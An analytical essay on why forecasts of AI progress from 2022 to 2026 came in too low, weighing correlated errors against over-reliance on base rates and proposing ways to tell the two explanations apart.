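A forecast may still be good even if its median was too low, as long as its range was wide enough to include what happened. In the 2022 tournament, the three benchmark scores fell between the 80th and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters' forecasts, which is within the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile but above the interquartile range. The experts did better, as the scores fell between the 57th and 79th percentiles of their forecasts.

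Todd's record is similar. For three of the forecasts he made for LEAP, the outcome fell within his stated range. For the two where it fell outside, progress was much faster than he forecast.

Forecasters' ranges did worse on landmark events than on scores. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. Forecasts implied about a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem. In Kokotajlo's model, the speed-up that METR later estimated at Anthropic had less than a 4% chance. A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes see a 5% event happen, but three such events in 18 months is a lot. However, people remember and write about the unlikely events that occurred, and pay less attention to the many that did not.

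### One error counted many times

Astral Codex Ten reports that some forecasting experts think the misses all came from one mistake, which was underestimating the general pace of AI progress between 2022 and 2026.

Suppose n forecasts have errors of equal variance, s², and every pair of errors has a correlation of r. The variance of the average error is then

(s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the errors were independent, m forecasts would give a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent forecasts the n correlated ones are worth:

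m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as 1.9 independent questions (20/10.5). With a correlation of 0.2, they would carry as much as about four. At a correlation of 0.5, asking more questions hardly helps, since even a thousand carry slightly less information than two independent ones.

Correlated errors make a run of misses in the same direction less surprising. A well-calibrated forecaster with independent errors has about a one in 5,000 chance of seeing the outcome land above the median forecast on at least 18 of 20 questions. If the errors are instead normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of questions, every count from 0 to 20 is equally likely, so the chance is 3 in 21, or 14%.

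Nobody has measured how correlated the errors in these forecasts are. AI Digest found that most answers to its survey were positively correlated, but this only shows that people who forecast high on one question tended to do so on others. It doesn't show that the errors were correlated. A high correlation between errors is still plausible, because the same few models set the records on most benchmarks.

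If this explanation is right, future forecasts are as likely to be too high as too low, as long as forecasters start from the current pace of progress. Progress doesn't have to slow down to compensate for the earlier surprise.

Forecasters have had several chances to adjust, because each new survey starts from the latest results. A shared error can therefore recur only if the pace of progress surprises people again. The tournament's 2022 forecasts were too low, as were LEAP's in late 2025 and spring 2026 and the forecasts about mathematics in summer 2026. If these four periods were independent and forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of all four being too low would be one in 16. But the periods overlap, and the AI Digest survey had mixed results.

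### Relying too much on base rates

The other explanation is that superforecasters' usual method works badly for AI. They typically start from a base rate, how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it slightly for present circumstances. Astral Codex Ten suggests that in AI this may do worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains that come from more computing power.

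The forecasts for the Millennium Prize Problems fit this account. One problem solved in 25 years gives a base rate of 4% a year, or about 2% for the second half of 2026. The leading forecasters' 5% looks like that 2% adjusted upward, even though AI had already settled famous open problems.

The experts' time-horizon forecasts were also below the trend. Their median for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, METR's doubling time since 2019 gives 3.7 hours by then, and its doubling time since 2023 gives 5.8. Todd describes making a milder version of this mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected a benchmark score that had risen from 2% to 4% to go from 10% to 12% later, when steady exponential progress would have taken it from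 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts have been more accurate since.

But extending trends has also failed. AI Digest's respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because they expected the steep climb to continue, and AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Base rates worked well for GDP and employment, which change slowly. Raising every AI forecast by a fixed amount would therefore replace one error with another. The Forecasting Research Institute's staff describe a similar problem with AI models used as forecasters. When told to adopt the views of people who expect very fast progress, the models raise their estimates for everything about AI without working out what those views imply.

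Correlated errors also limit how strongly the record can support this second explanation. Suppose a faulty method gives forecasts that are too low 80% of the time, and a sound one 50% of the time. Each independent miss on the low side then multiplies the odds that the method is faulty by 1.6. Two such misses raise the probability from 50% to 72%. Twenty would make it nearly certain, but under the correlated-error formula, the AI forecasts so far probably count as far fewer than 20 independent ones.

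### Whether later surveys corrected the error

If forecasters learn from their misses, their later forecasts should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. The direction of their revisions should also be unpredictable, because a forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year has reason to raise it now.

ESPAI's date for HLMI has moved earlier in every round since 2016, which suggests that researchers as a group update their forecasts too slowly. Even after two years of rapid progress since ChatGPT, the 2024 respondents still expected AI to take three decades to solve a Millennium-type problem.

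LEAP provides a better test than ESPAI because it asks the same people again. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, panelists revised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, where one level separates the technology of a century from that of a millennium. The average rose by 0.20 levels for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters had been the most sceptical about AI in 2022. About three-quarters of the experts and superforecasters stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. Yet the panel's time-horizon forecasts in the spring round were again too low.

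In November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz worries that some have overreacted and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than one possibility. If he is right, their next forecasts will overestimate progress.

### What would separate the two explanations

LEAP's questions about the end of 2026 resolve within weeks, but they will add little evidence because they cover the same surprising year as the known misses. Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 by people who have seen those misses would be a much better test. If most outcomes are above the medians again, the forecasting method is probably at fault. If they fall on both sides, the earlier misses are more likely to have come from a single error.

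Analysts could also use LEAP panelists' written reasons to identify who starts from base rates and who extends recent trends, then compare the two groups' accuracy on the same questions. The trend-extenders have probably done better since 2022, but unexpectedly fast progress would favour them even if their method were no better. A year of slow progress would be more informative. If the trend-extenders' forecasts were then far too high and the base-rate forecasts were close, the trend-extenders' earlier advantage would look like luck.

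Forecasts of other fast-growing technologies can also test the use of base rates. If forecasters who rely on base rates have repeatedly underestimated the spread of solar power too, for instance, then the method handles exponential growth badly, and there is no reason to expect AI forecasts that use it to avoid the same problem.
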